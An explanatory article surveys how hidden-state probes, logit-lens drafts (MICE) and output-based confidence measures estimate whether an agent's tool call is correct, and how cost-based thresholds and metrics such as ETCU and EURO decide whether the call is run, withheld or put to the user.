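# Using a language model's internal activations to decide whether a tool call is reliable enough to run

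## What a tool call is and how a model's activations can be read

A tool call is a structured request, with a function name and arguments, that a language model writes and a program executes. Tool calls let a model query a database, send a payment or delete a file. An agent is a language model that works through a task by making such calls. Some calls are wrong, and the damage from running them may be hard to undo. Researchers have therefore built confidence estimators, which estimate the probability that a proposed call is correct so that software can hold back doubtful ones. Many estimators use activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Others use only the model's output. Much of the research is about whether activations improve these estimates.

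### From a request to an executed call

The developer of an application first describes the available tools to the model. OpenAI's programming guide *Function calling* defines each function with a JSON schema, which lists the arguments and the type each one must have, such as a number or a piece of text. The application sends these definitions to the model with the user's request. The model replies with a tool call, which is only text. The application then runs the matching code and sends the result back, and the model writes its answer for the user. Because the application runs the code, it can use a confidence estimator to assess the call first and refuse to run it if necessary.

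How much a check is worth depends on how much harm a wrong call would do. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) contrast two mistakes, both of them well-formed calls. In the first, a user asks how many grand slams Serena Williams has won, and the model writes `tennis_reference_count_grand_slams(name="venus williams")`, so the user gets a wrong number. In the second, a user asks the model to remove a file named slash.txt, and the model writes `cli(args="rm -rf /")`, a command to delete everything on the file system.

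### Kinds of error

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, sort wrong calls into six kinds, from unparseable text to a plausible but wrong value. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, also count the choice of a real tool that does not suit the request. Suppose a user asks for the chance of rain in Sydney over the next five days, and the right call is `forecast_weather(location="Sydney", days=5)`. The errors would look like this:

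| Error | Example | Does a schema check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken syntax | a missing bracket | Yes |
| Wrong type | `days="five"` | Yes |
| Invented name | a function `rain_chance` that does not exist | Yes |
| Missing argument | no `location` | Yes, if the schema requires it |
| Wrong value of the right type | `days=3` | No |
| Wrong tool | a real function that returns past weather | No |
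| Unnecessary call | the user only said thank you | No |

A schema check is ordinary code that compares the call with the function's definition. It takes very little compute and doesn't need to estimate a probability, but it misses many wrong values and unnecessary calls. Yeats and colleagues ran 18 models on 750 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test of tool use. One of them, Qwen3-8B, got 11.2% of the calls wrong, and wrong values and unnecessary calls made up more than half of those errors. They made up more than four fifths of the errors on about 35,800 further requests from a dataset called Glaive. Running the call doesn't always reveal such errors either, since the tennis lookup would have returned a number without any error message.

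Another failure is that the model doesn't call a tool when it should. No check on a proposed call can catch this, because there are no call tokens to score. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, found 311 such cases among 4,147 agent steps.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates it using the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model used in several of the experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so the hidden states for a 20-token tool call contain about 2.6 million numbers.

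The model computes its output directly from only the last layer's hidden state. It multiplies this state by a table of learned numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get one score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then picks the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

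A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states while the language model itself stays unchanged. In its simplest form, the one Yeats and colleagues use, it is a logistic regression:

P(wrong call) = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is a hidden state, such as the one at the last token of the call. The weights w set how much each number in z counts, b is a constant, and the function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A researcher collects a few hundred or a few thousand calls, labels each one correct or wrong, and fits w and b to the labels.

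A probe that reads the model's hidden states might judge a tool call's reliability better than the model's own token probabilities do. The model computes those probabilities from the last hidden state, so that state holds at least as much information about the next token as they do, and it may hold more. But a probe that reads a single state doesn't get the probabilities of the other tokens in the call, and it has to find the useful pattern among thousands of numbers with limited examples. Only experiments can show whether the probe does better in practice.

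The idea predates its use on tool calls. Healy and colleagues recount that in 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell showed that classifiers trained on hidden states can detect when a model produces false statements. Over the next two years, researchers tested such classifiers mainly on factual questions and summaries.

### Confidence measures taken from the output

Raw confidence is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of the call. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give a raw confidence of 0.68. The product shrinks as calls get longer, even when each token's probability stays the same. Ten tokens at 0.95 give 0.60, and forty give 0.13. In the MICE paper, Subramani and colleagues leave out the formatting tokens that appear in every call, because including them made the estimate noisier.

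Perplexity removes the effect of length. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

where T is the number of tokens and p_t the probability of token t. If every token has probability 0.95, perplexity is 1.05 for ten tokens and for forty. Higher values mean less confidence. Bhandari and Lingthep use the average negative log-probability itself, without the exponential, which puts calls in exactly the same order.

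Averaging can hide a single uncertain token. Take a forty-token call in which 39 tokens have probability 0.99 and one, perhaps the token that decides between Serena and Venus, has probability 0.3. Its perplexity is 1.04, so it looks slightly safer than the call with 0.95 everywhere. Raw confidence ranks the two calls the same way. Subramani and colleagues tried using the minimum token probability instead of the product, but it made little difference.

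Token entropy depends on the whole probability distribution at each position, including the tokens the model did not write. It is −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary, and the usual score is the mean over the tokens of the call. If the model wrote a token with probability 0.5 and one other token had the remaining 0.5, entropy is 0.69. If fifty other tokens had 0.01 each instead, it is 2.65. In practice, entropy is usually higher when token probability is lower. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between entropy and low token probability, measured on the tool calls of failed attempts during training. Entropy is harder to obtain than token probability because it requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. *AlphaDiana* (2026) uses only the few most likely tokens at each position, and finds that low entropy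 can accompany wrong answers.

Sampling consistency is how much several independently generated answers to the same request agree. Bhandari and Lingthep generate four outputs per step, one with the model's randomness switched off and three with it on. The score is the share that match the most common call, so three matches give 0.75. Only four scores are possible, so many calls tie. The score is also 0.75 when the three random outputs agree with each other but differ from the call that would actually run. A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 1. The method also multiplies the compute needed for generation.

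Stated confidence is the simplest of these measures to obtain, because it only requires asking the model how sure it is. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usefulness of stated confidence as mixed.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence estimator can be good in two different ways. It can give accurate probabilities, and it can rank correct calls above wrong ones.

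Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the actual frequency of outcomes. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) gives the example of a weather forecast. It should rain on 10% of the days when the forecast chance of rain is 10%. Likewise, out of 100 tool calls with a stated probability of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The traditional measure, expected calibration error, sorts calls into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of calls in each bin. Suppose one bin has 60 calls with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 75% are correct, and another has 40 calls with an average confidence of 0.3, of which 40% are correct. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so the error is 0.13.

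However, the result depends on where one draws the bins, and a tiny change in a prediction can push it into another bin and change the result a lot. Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth version, smECE, has no bins. At each probability level, it averages the gaps between outcome and prediction over a neighbourhood of calls with similar predictions, giving closer calls more weight, and then adds up the absolute values of these averages across the range. The width of the neighbourhood depends on the data. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), one chooses the width that equals the resulting smECE, which a simple search can find.

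If an estimator gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 calls and 70 are correct, its smECE is 0.20. A base-rate estimator, which gives every call the model's average accuracy, would give each of them 0.7 and have an smECE of 0, but its scores would not distinguish correct calls from incorrect ones. Calibration error alone is therefore a poor guide to which calls to run.

AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a random wrong call gets a higher error score than a random correct one. Suppose two wrong calls have error scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three correct calls have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of a wrong and a correct call, the wrong call has the higher score in five, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dividing all five scores by ten would make them poorly calibrated but leave AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on their order.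 It can therefore be computed for perplexity too, even though perplexity isn't a probability.

### Correcting raw confidence with past results

Raw confidence tends to be badly calibrated, but its errors are often regular enough to correct. One way to correct them is the histogram regression estimator (HRE), which sorts past calls with known outcomes into bins by raw confidence. Subramani and colleagues use 25 bins in the MICE paper, each 0.04 wide. A new call with a raw confidence of 0.50 falls in the 0.48 to 0.52 bin. If that bin holds 40 past calls and 30 were correct, the new call gets a probability of 0.75.

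Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression (NWKR) does the same without bins. The new probability is a weighted average of all past outcomes, counting 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one, with more weight on past calls whose raw confidence is closer to the new call's. If the only past calls are a correct one with weight 1, a wrong one with weight 0.6 and a correct one with weight 0.1, the estimate is (1 + 0 + 0.1) / 1.7, or about 0.65. Błasiok and Nakkiran use this regression for the calibration diagrams that accompany smECE, so NWKR should do well on smECE, as the MICE paper points out.

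HRE and NWKR both use only the raw confidence of a call, so two calls with the same raw confidence get the same probability, even if one is a harmless lookup with the right name in it and the other is a mistake. A probe could in principle distinguish them. HRE and NWKR are also fairer baselines for a probe than raw confidence is, because they too learn from labelled calls. If a probe beats only raw confidence, its advantage may come from the labels rather than the activations.

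### Labels from reference calls

All of this requires knowing which past calls were correct. In most of the experiments, a program checks this by comparing the model's call with the reference call that the dataset stores for each request. The MICE paper counts a call as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. Healy and colleagues compare the function names, and then the arguments after putting them into a standard form.

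In an example from *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), a user wants Italian restaurants in New York. The reference call has the location "New York" and the model writes "NYC". Exact matching marks the call wrong, even though the search returns the same restaurants. The same problem arises in scoring the choice of tool. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) points out that a large collection can contain several tools that would do the job, while the dataset gives credit for only one.

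*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) measured how often benchmarks' official verdicts are wrong. Three experts reviewed 496 runs from four tool-use benchmarks and disagreed with the verdict in 92 of them (18.5%). For the newest version of BFCL, they disagreed in 40 of 200. Some runs failed over punctuation, others because the reference was wrong. In one task, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered 708 dollars but failed because the reference answer, 1,628 dollars, included the cancelled flights. Some runs also passed wrongly, including one in which the agent handed a customer over to a human when it should have processed two returns. The tasks were often long, with several steps, so the error rate could well be lower for the single calls used in most probe experiments.

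A language model can make the comparison instead. In *PluginEval*, Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026) use a model to judge whether the arguments mean the same as those in the reference, and forbid it to accept a call just because it looks plausible. This handles cases like "NYC". But such judges are not reliably better. Vaghasiya and colleagues found the highest rate of disagreement in their audit, 30.5%, on a benchmark that relies on a language model as judge.

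A probe trained on flawed labels can learn their flaws. If a model usually writes "NYC" where the dataset has "New York", its correct calls are labeled as errors, and a probe can score well by detecting this habit. Healy and colleagues acknowledge that such labels reproduce the dataset's problems, and that it remains difficult to decide whether two calls are equivalent except by string matching.

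### Who can read activations

Only someone with a model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, can run the model and read its hidden states. The developer always has the weights, as Subramani and colleagues note in the ACUTE paper. Everyone else can read activations only in open-weight models, which developers release for download. The MICE paper acknowledges that this rules out some of the most capable models, and all 18 models that Yeats and colleagues studied are open-weight. Customers who use a closed model over the internet get its text, and they get token probabilities only if the developer chooses to return them. They can still use repeated sampling and stated confidence, which need only the text.

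The software that runs a model can limit which activations are readable, even for someone who has the weights. Yeats and colleagues generated their calls with vLLM, a program for running models fast, which at the time gave access only to the last layer's hidden states. To get the other layers, they ran each finished call through a second, slower program. That is fine for research, but a live system built this way would have to process the text a second time before deciding whether to run the call.

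## Deciding when to run a call from the costs of being right and wrong

A call with an 85% chance of being correct is worth running if it looks up tennis results, but probably not if it deletes files. The decision depends on how likely the call is to be correct and how harmful it would be to run a wrong call or skip a correct one. Decision theory combines these into a threshold, the minimum probability of being correct at which the call should run. We can also use these harms to score a confidence estimator by how much it helps an agent.

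### The threshold rule

The agent can run a call or abstain, and the call can be correct or wrong. In the MICE paper, Subramani and colleagues give each of the four outcomes a payoff:

| | Call is correct | Call is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run | tp (true positive) | fp (false positive) |
| Abstain | fn (false negative) | tn (true negative) |

Normally the value of running a correct call (tp) is positive and the value of running a wrong one (fp) is negative, sometimes very negative. The values of skipping a call (fn and tn) are close to zero, or slightly below it because the agent spent time on a call that never ran.

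Let p be the probability that the call is correct. The average payoffs of the two choices are:

run: p · tp + (1 − p) · fp

abstain: p · fn + (1 − p) · tn

Running is better when the first is larger. Collecting the terms in p on one side and the terms in 1 − p on the other gives:

p · (tp − fn) > (1 − p) · (tn − fp)

On the left is what the agent gains by running a correct call, and on the right what it saves by holding back a wrong one, each weighted by its probability. Solving for p gives the threshold τ:

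run if p > τ = (tn − fp) / ((tp − fn) + (tn − fp))

Suppose an agent proposes a payment. Running a correct payment is worth 10 (tp) and running a wrong one is worth −100 (fp). Holding back either kind is worth −1 (fn and tn), because a person then has to deal with it. The threshold is 99 / (11 + 99), or 0.9. If the payment has a 0.95 probability of being correct, running it has an expected value of 4.5, compared with −1 for abstaining. At 0.85, the expected value of running it is −6.5, so the agent should abstain.

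Only the two differences, tp − fn and tn − fp, affect the threshold. It therefore doesn't matter what units the payoffs are in, or where zero is. Subramani and colleagues use this freedom to set tp to 1 and fn to 0. They then also set tn to 0, because a call that doesn't run has the same immediate effect whether or not it was correct. That leaves one number to choose, fp, and the rule becomes:

run if p > |fp| / (1 + |fp|)

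They use three settings:

| Risk | fp | Threshold | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −1/9 | 0.1 | Nine wrong calls cancel out one correct call |
| Medium | −1 | 0.5 | One wrong call cancels out one correct call |
| High | −9 | 0.9 | One wrong call cancels out nine correct calls |

Setting tn equal to fn is an approximation, because what happens after a call is withheld may depend on whether the call was correct. Subramani and colleagues point out that asking the user a clarifying question may be slightly easier when it was. That would put fn above tn and raise the threshold. With fn at 0.1, the high-risk threshold rises only from 0.900 to 0.909.

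In *CATWAY*, a study of robots that follow spoken or written instructions, Derner (2026) traces the rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to answer.

### Why low calibration error is not enough

The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose an estimator gives a probability of 0.95 to a group of payments of which only 80% are correct. The agent runs them all and gets an average of −12 per payment, compared with −1 if it had held them back.

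Calibration alone doesn't make an estimator useful, however. The base-rate estimator gives every call the same score, the model's average accuracy, so it can't help the agent choose between calls. If the model gets 70% of its calls right, the agent runs every call at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.9.

In the ACUTE paper, Subramani and colleagues compare four hypothetical estimators for a model that is right half the time. The first is an oracle, which gives 1 to every correct call and 0 to every wrong one. The second gives 0.75 to correct calls and 0.25 to wrong ones. The third always gives 0.5, the base rate, and the fourth picks a random number between 0.25 and 0.75. The second estimator separates correct from wrong calls perfectly, but its calibration error, 0.25, is the worst of the four. An agent using it would make no mistakes at medium risk, but at high risk it would never run a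 call, because 0.75 is below the 0.9 needed to run one. The calibration error is 0.25 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the risk.

The 0.75/0.25 estimator is also easy to fix. In a small set of labelled past calls, every call scored 0.75 would be correct and every call scored 0.25 would be wrong, so the histogram method would replace the two scores with 1 and 0. Remapping scores this way can't help the base-rate estimator, because it gives every call the same score.

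### Expected tool-calling utility

Subramani and colleagues introduced expected tool-calling utility (ETCU) in the MICE paper to measure how well an agent does when it follows the threshold rule. It is the average payoff per proposed call. In the simplified form, this is:

ETCU = (N_tp + fp · N_fp) / N

Here N_tp is the number of correct calls the agent runs, N_fp the number of wrong calls it runs, and N the number of calls proposed. Suppose the model proposes 100 calls, and the agent runs 40 correct ones and 5 wrong ones. At medium risk, ETCU is (40 − 5) / 100, or 0.35. At high risk, it is (40 − 9 × 5) / 100, or −0.05, which is worse than the 0 the agent would get by running nothing.

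Medical researchers have for years used the same formula, which they call "net benefit", to measure whether a test helps doctors decide whom to treat. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes net benefit as the number of true positives minus τ / (1 − τ) times the number of false positives. In the simplified form of ETCU, τ / (1 − τ) equals |fp|.

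To get one number for all risk levels, Subramani and colleagues calculate ETCU at 999 thresholds from 0.001 to 0.999, each with the matching value of fp, and average the results. This average is the area under the ETCU curve. One can also work it out call by call. A correct call with probability p adds p to the total, and a wrong call adds p + ln(1 − p), which is negative for p above 0. A wrong call at 0.5 therefore subtracts 0.19, and a wrong call at 0.99 subtracts 3.6, because the agent would run the call at 0.99 even when a mistake does 98 times as much harm as a success does good. A few confident mistakes can make the whole area negative, as happened with raw confidence for two of the three models in the MICE experiments.

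### EURO

The area under ETCU has no lower limit, and its highest possible value is the model's accuracy. A score of 0.4 is therefore excellent for a model that is right half the time but poor for one that is right 90% of the time. Expected utility renormalized by the oracle (EURO), from the ACUTE paper, instead runs from 0 to 1.

Subramani and colleagues start from the two differences in the threshold rule and give them names:

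- the net utility of correctly trusting, U_ct = tp − fn
- the net utility of correctly abstaining, U_ca = tn − fp

For the payments, these are 11 and 99. Dividing each by their sum, 110, gives 1 − τ = 0.1 and the threshold τ = 0.9.

Now imagine an agent that makes every decision wrongly. It runs all the wrong calls and holds back all the correct ones. Compared with this agent, any other agent gains U_ct for each correct call it runs and U_ca for each wrong call it holds back. Its total gain is U_ct · N_tp + U_ca · N_tn, where N_tn is the number of wrong calls held back. An oracle runs every correct call and holds back every wrong one, so it gains U_ct · N_correct + U_ca · N_wrong. EURO is the first gain divided by the second. After dividing top and bottom by U_ct + U_ca, it is:

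EURO = ((1 − τ) · N_tp + τ · N_tn) / ((1 − τ) · N_correct + τ · N_wrong)

For a model that is right half the time, EURO reduces to 1 − τ times the share of correct calls that the agent runs, plus τ times the share of wrong calls that it holds back. With the base-rate estimator, the agent runs every call when the threshold τ is below 0.5, which gives a EURO of 1 − τ, and runs none when τ is above 0.5, which gives τ. As τ rises from 0 to 1, EURO falls from 1 to 0.5 and then climbs back to 1, so the area under the curve is 0.75.

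With the 0.75/0.25 estimator, the agent runs everything below a threshold of 0.25 and nothing from 0.75 up. In between it makes no mistakes and gets 1. The middle part contributes 0.5 to the area and the two ends 0.219 each, which makes about 0.94. The same calculations for all four estimators give:

| Estimator | Calibration error | Area under ETCU | Area under EURO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
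| 0.75 if correct, 0.25 if wrong | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Base rate (always 0.5) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Random between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.13 | 0.73 |

Both areas put the estimators in a sensible order, and calibration error does not.

ETCU assumes that every abstention earns 0, whether the withheld call was correct or wrong. EURO drops this assumption, as Subramani (2026) explains in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, an overview of this line of work. With EURO, the values of withholding a correct call (fn) and withholding a wrong one (tn) can be set to any number, and the agent gets explicit credit for withholding wrong calls.

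For the same calls and threshold, ETCU and EURO rank estimators identically, because ETCU is EURO multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The rankings can differ only when estimators are compared by area, because the two metrics weight the risk levels differently.

The area under EURO is also closely related to a much older measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). For a model that is right half the time, the area is exactly 1 minus the Brier score. The base-rate estimator for such a model is always off by 0.5, so its Brier score is 0.25 and its area is 0.75. The ACUTE paper criticizes the Brier score for ignoring the level of risk, but averaging EURO over all levels ignores it too. Unlike the Brier score, EURO also gives a score at each level of risk.

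An estimator can also get a high area without any information about individual calls. The base-rate estimator gets 0.75 for a model that is right half the time and 0.86 for one that is right 90% of the time. An estimator's area is therefore meaningful only when compared with the base-rate estimator's area for the same model.

### Averages over all risk levels

An agent that makes payments operates at one or a few risk levels, so an average over all risk levels can favour an estimator that does worse at the levels the agent faces. In one example, 50 of 100 proposed calls are correct. One estimator gives a probability of 1 to 20 of the correct calls and 0.375 to the other 80, of which 30 are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its areas under EURO and ETCU are 0.81 and 0.26, lower than the 0.94 and 0.36 of the 0.75/0.25 estimator. At high risk, however, an agent using it runs the 20 calls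 given a probability of 1 and earns 0.2 per proposed call, while an agent using the 0.75/0.25 estimator runs nothing and earns 0.

Statisticians have had the same argument about medical tests. Flores and colleagues recount the objection that the Brier score gives weight to trade-offs no doctor would consider plausible, and they respond by averaging only over plausible thresholds, such as 5% to 20% for a biopsy decision. The ACUTE paper partly addresses the problem by also reporting the area for the low, middle and high thirds of the range. But the high third starts at a threshold of 0.67, where the harm of a wrong call is twice the benefit of a correct one, and also includes 0.99, where the harm is 99 times the benefit.

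### Different payoffs for different calls

Using a single value of fp for a whole dataset is a simplification. The MICE paper by Subramani and colleagues acknowledges that payoffs often depend on the function and its arguments, and that a careful designer would set them for each combination of correct and chosen action. For example, the command-line tool that removes slash.txt can also erase the whole file system if given different arguments.

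Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, compare a read-only search with an irreversible transfer of money, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. The agent applies a low-risk threshold to the search and a stricter, high-risk threshold to the transfer, so it should run the search and hold back the transfer. CASEL, their system for checking tool calls before they run, estimates how serious a mistake would be by multiplying a fixed severity rating for the tool by a factor for the size of the action, such as the amount of money or the number of records. The severity rating reflects things like write access and the sensitivity of the data. CASEL then runs the call, verifies it, tries it in a sandbox or asks a person for approval.

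A simulation tested this with 20 runs of 6,000 tasks, each with 20 calls. A task counted as harmful if at least one serious mistake got through. When the system chose which calls to check by their probability of error alone, 14.75% of tasks were harmful. CASEL reduced this to 7.02% with the same amount of computing. Choosing the calls with the highest product of probability and severity reduced it to 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of calls to a person, compared with 8.7% for CASEL. Choosing by severity alone gave the lowest share of harmful tasks, 4.38%, but also the most approvals and the lowest rate of completed tasks among these four methods.

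In this simulation, knowing how bad a mistake would be did more to prevent serious harm than knowing how likely it was. This is a useful caution for work on confidence estimators, but the result depends on numbers that Zhang and colleagues assumed. For instance, they assumed that human approval removes 96% of errors, and they gave the system fairly accurate severity estimates. The ranking could be different with real tools and users.

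Calls within a task also affect each other. In the simulation, the share of harmful tasks rose to 11.82% when the system kept a running total of the risk taken in a task and became stricter once that total reached a limit. This happened because the system used its checks on low-risk calls late in the task.

### Who sets the payoffs

Subramani and colleagues suggest having a domain expert set the benefit of a correct call and the cost of a wrong one, or learning these values from people's preferences. The choice matters most for the most dangerous calls. If a designer can't decide whether a wrong deletion is 9 or 99 times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold could be 0.90 or 0.99. It is also hard to verify that an estimator is accurate at that level. Among 100 calls with a stated probability of 0.99, we would expect one error if the estimate is right and two if the true accuracy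 is 98%. Telling these apart takes a few thousand labelled calls in that range alone, while the whole test set in the MICE experiments has 750.

Keeping the payoffs separate from the probability lets the designer adjust to new payoffs by changing the threshold, without retraining the estimator.

A simpler idea is to tell the language model the costs and let it decide. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studied when models act and when they pass a decision to a person, using recorded human decisions in areas such as loan approval and content moderation. The thresholds implied by the models' behaviour varied a lot, and neither model size nor architecture predicted them. The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also miscalibrated. Changing the prompt helped mainly with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

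Derner compared the two approaches on instructions for household robots. Stating the costs in the prompt reduced the average loss per instruction from 0.83 to 0.57, while a separate rule that applied the same costs to calibrated probabilities reduced it to 0.28. The comparison isn't quite even, because the rule learned from 432 labelled examples and used eleven model outputs per decision instead of one. In new settings, the rule's advantage over the prompt was smaller and was statistically significant for only two of the six model configurations.

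### Asking the user

Often the agent has a third option: it can show the call to the user and ask whether to run it. Suppose this costs c, in the same units as the other payoffs, and the user always judges correctly. In the simplified form, the average payoffs are:

run: p − (1 − p) · |fp|

ask: p − c

abstain: 0

When the agent asks, the user approves a correct call, which is worth 1, and rejects a wrong one, which is worth 0. The agent pays c in both cases. Asking beats abstaining when p is above c. It beats running when (1 − p) · |fp| is more than c, in other words when the expected damage exceeds the price of the question. Asking is therefore best when:

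c < p < 1 − c / |fp|

At high risk, with a penalty c of 0.1 for asking, the agent should ask whenever the probability that the call is correct is between 0.1 and 0.989. That range includes nearly all the calls it would otherwise have held back and most of those it would have run. At a probability of 0.5, the expected payoff is 0.4 for asking, 0 for abstaining and −4 for running. At low risk, asking is never worth the same penalty, because the lower and upper limits of the range are both 0.1. In general, asking is best for some probabilities only if c is smaller than the threshold |fp| / (1 + |fp|).

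The smaller the penalty for asking the user, c, the less a confidence estimator can add. If the user always judges correctly, an agent that asks about every call scores an average of the model's accuracy minus c. A perfect estimator makes the questions unnecessary and scores the accuracy itself, so even a perfect estimator adds only c per call. For a model that is right half the time, with c at 0.1, the average score rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

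But users make mistakes and approve calls without reading them. If the user catches only 80% of wrong calls, then at high risk and a probability of 0.5, asking has an expected payoff of −0.5 and the agent should abstain. Derner's general condition is that asking is best when the cost of the question plus the expected cost of the decision that follows is less than the cost of acting or refusing immediately.

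The same method works with more options. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that if each option's payoff is a straight line in the probability, the highest line at each probability gives the best achievable payoff. The thresholds are where one line replaces another as the highest.

A user can also supply information that leads to a better call. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent that estimates how much an answer would improve its final choice and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of the question. They compared it with agents that keep asking until their stated confidence reaches a fixed threshold. In a guessing game played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best threshold was 0.9 when a question cost 0.01 and 0.5 when it cost 0.10. The threshold fell as the cost rose, just as the upper limit in the formula above falls as c rises. A designer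 therefore has to retune a fixed threshold whenever the cost changes.

Without retuning, their own agent matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It failed when the penalty for asking a question was high, scoring −0.96 at a penalty of 0.20, while an agent that never asked scored 0. The experiments also apply the same penalty to every question, although a tenth question probably annoys people more than the first.

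Derner's system, CATWAY, decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. It assigns a penalty of 20 to executing an unsafe instruction, 4 to refusing a clear one and 1 to asking about a clear one. Under CATWAY's penalties, if the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should execute when the probability of "clear" is above 18/19 (about 0.95), refuse when it is below 0.4 and ask in between. In tests with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step, CATWAY executed none of 142 unsafe instructions. It was somewhat less useful, though, immediately executing 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for a model that chose directly between the three actions.

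CATWAY combines ten sampled answers with the model's own ratings of how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the instruction is, so it doesn't need access to activations. Derner also tried the ten samples alone, and found that in two of the six configurations the robot never executed a clear instruction. The ten answers were nearly always unanimous, so almost every clear instruction got the same probability, which was slightly too low to justify executing. Any estimator with only a few possible scores can fail like this at a strict threshold. A probe would avoid the problem because its score is continuous, but adding the model's ratings also avoided it.

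## MICE: comparing what each layer would have written with the final call

Model-internal confidence estimation (MICE), which Subramani and colleagues published in April 2025, estimates the probability that a tool call is correct. A language model updates its hidden states layer by layer, and MICE reads a rough draft of the call from each layer. It measures how similar each draft is to the final call, then uses a small classifier to combine these similarities with the model's raw confidence into the estimate.

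Subramani and colleagues expected a call that forms gradually over the second half of the layers to deserve more trust than one that changes drastically in the last few layers. They suggested that a drastic late change could mean the model was unable to determine the right call. They expected this difference to hold even when both calls end up with the same token probabilities, which would mean the layers contain information that raw confidence lacks.

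Earlier work had found some evidence that late changes are a sign of difficulty. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions. They recorded the layer after which the model's top answer stopped changing, and how long the model had taken during training to settle on its answer. The two were positively correlated on all 11 tasks they reported, with coefficients from 0.16 to 0.66.

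But a difficult call isn't necessarily wrong. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that models settle on punctuation and words like "the" in fairly early layers, and on nouns and verbs much later. A call with an unusual place name might therefore settle late even when it is correct.

### Reading a draft from every layer

MICE gets the drafts with the logit lens, a technique from 2020 that multiplies an earlier layer's hidden state by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had stopped at that layer. This is possible because the hidden states of all layers have the same length. The results are often meaningful because each layer only adds a correction to the previous layer's vector, so the vectors may stay in roughly the same format.

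At each layer i and each token position t, MICE takes the token with the highest score:

y_t^(i) = argmax (h_{t−1}^(i) · W)

Here h_{t−1}^(i) is the hidden state of layer i at the previous position, and W is the unembedding matrix. For example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and there are two possible tokens, "in" and "365". The column of W for "in" is (0, 1.5) and the column for "365" is (2, 0). If the hidden state at layer 31 is (1, 2), "in" scores 3 and "365" scores 2, so the draft has "in" at this position. Layer 32 then adds (2, −1), giving (3, 1). Now "in" scores 1.5 and "365" scores 6, so the final call has "365".

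A layer's draft is a series of separate next-token predictions. The model has already written the final call, so the hidden state at each position depends on the call's actual earlier tokens, not on the layer's own earlier predictions. The draft therefore isn't quite what the layer would have written by itself.

Subramani and colleagues show Llama3-8B's drafts for two requests, one for the date exactly one year after October 15, 2022, and the other for the chance of rain in Sydney over the next five days.

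| Layer | Date request | Sydney request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Unrelated fragments of words and code | Unrelated fragments of words and code |
| 25 | Pieces of the question, but no tool name | Pieces of the question, with "weather" and "Sydney" |
| 31 | "add date" and the date 2022-10-15, but no number of days | "weather", part of "Sydney" and `"days": 5` |
| 32 (final) | `add_date` with the date 2022-10-15 and 365 days | `forecast_weather` with Sydney and 5 days |

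The drafts generally look random for about the first two thirds of the layers, then get closer to the final call, but still change a lot in the last layer. In the date example, the 365 appears only at layer 32. That should count against the call under the hypothesis, but the call is right, since 365 days after October 15, 2022 is October 15, 2023. A single late change is at most weak evidence of an error, so a classifier has to learn from many calls how much such changes matter.

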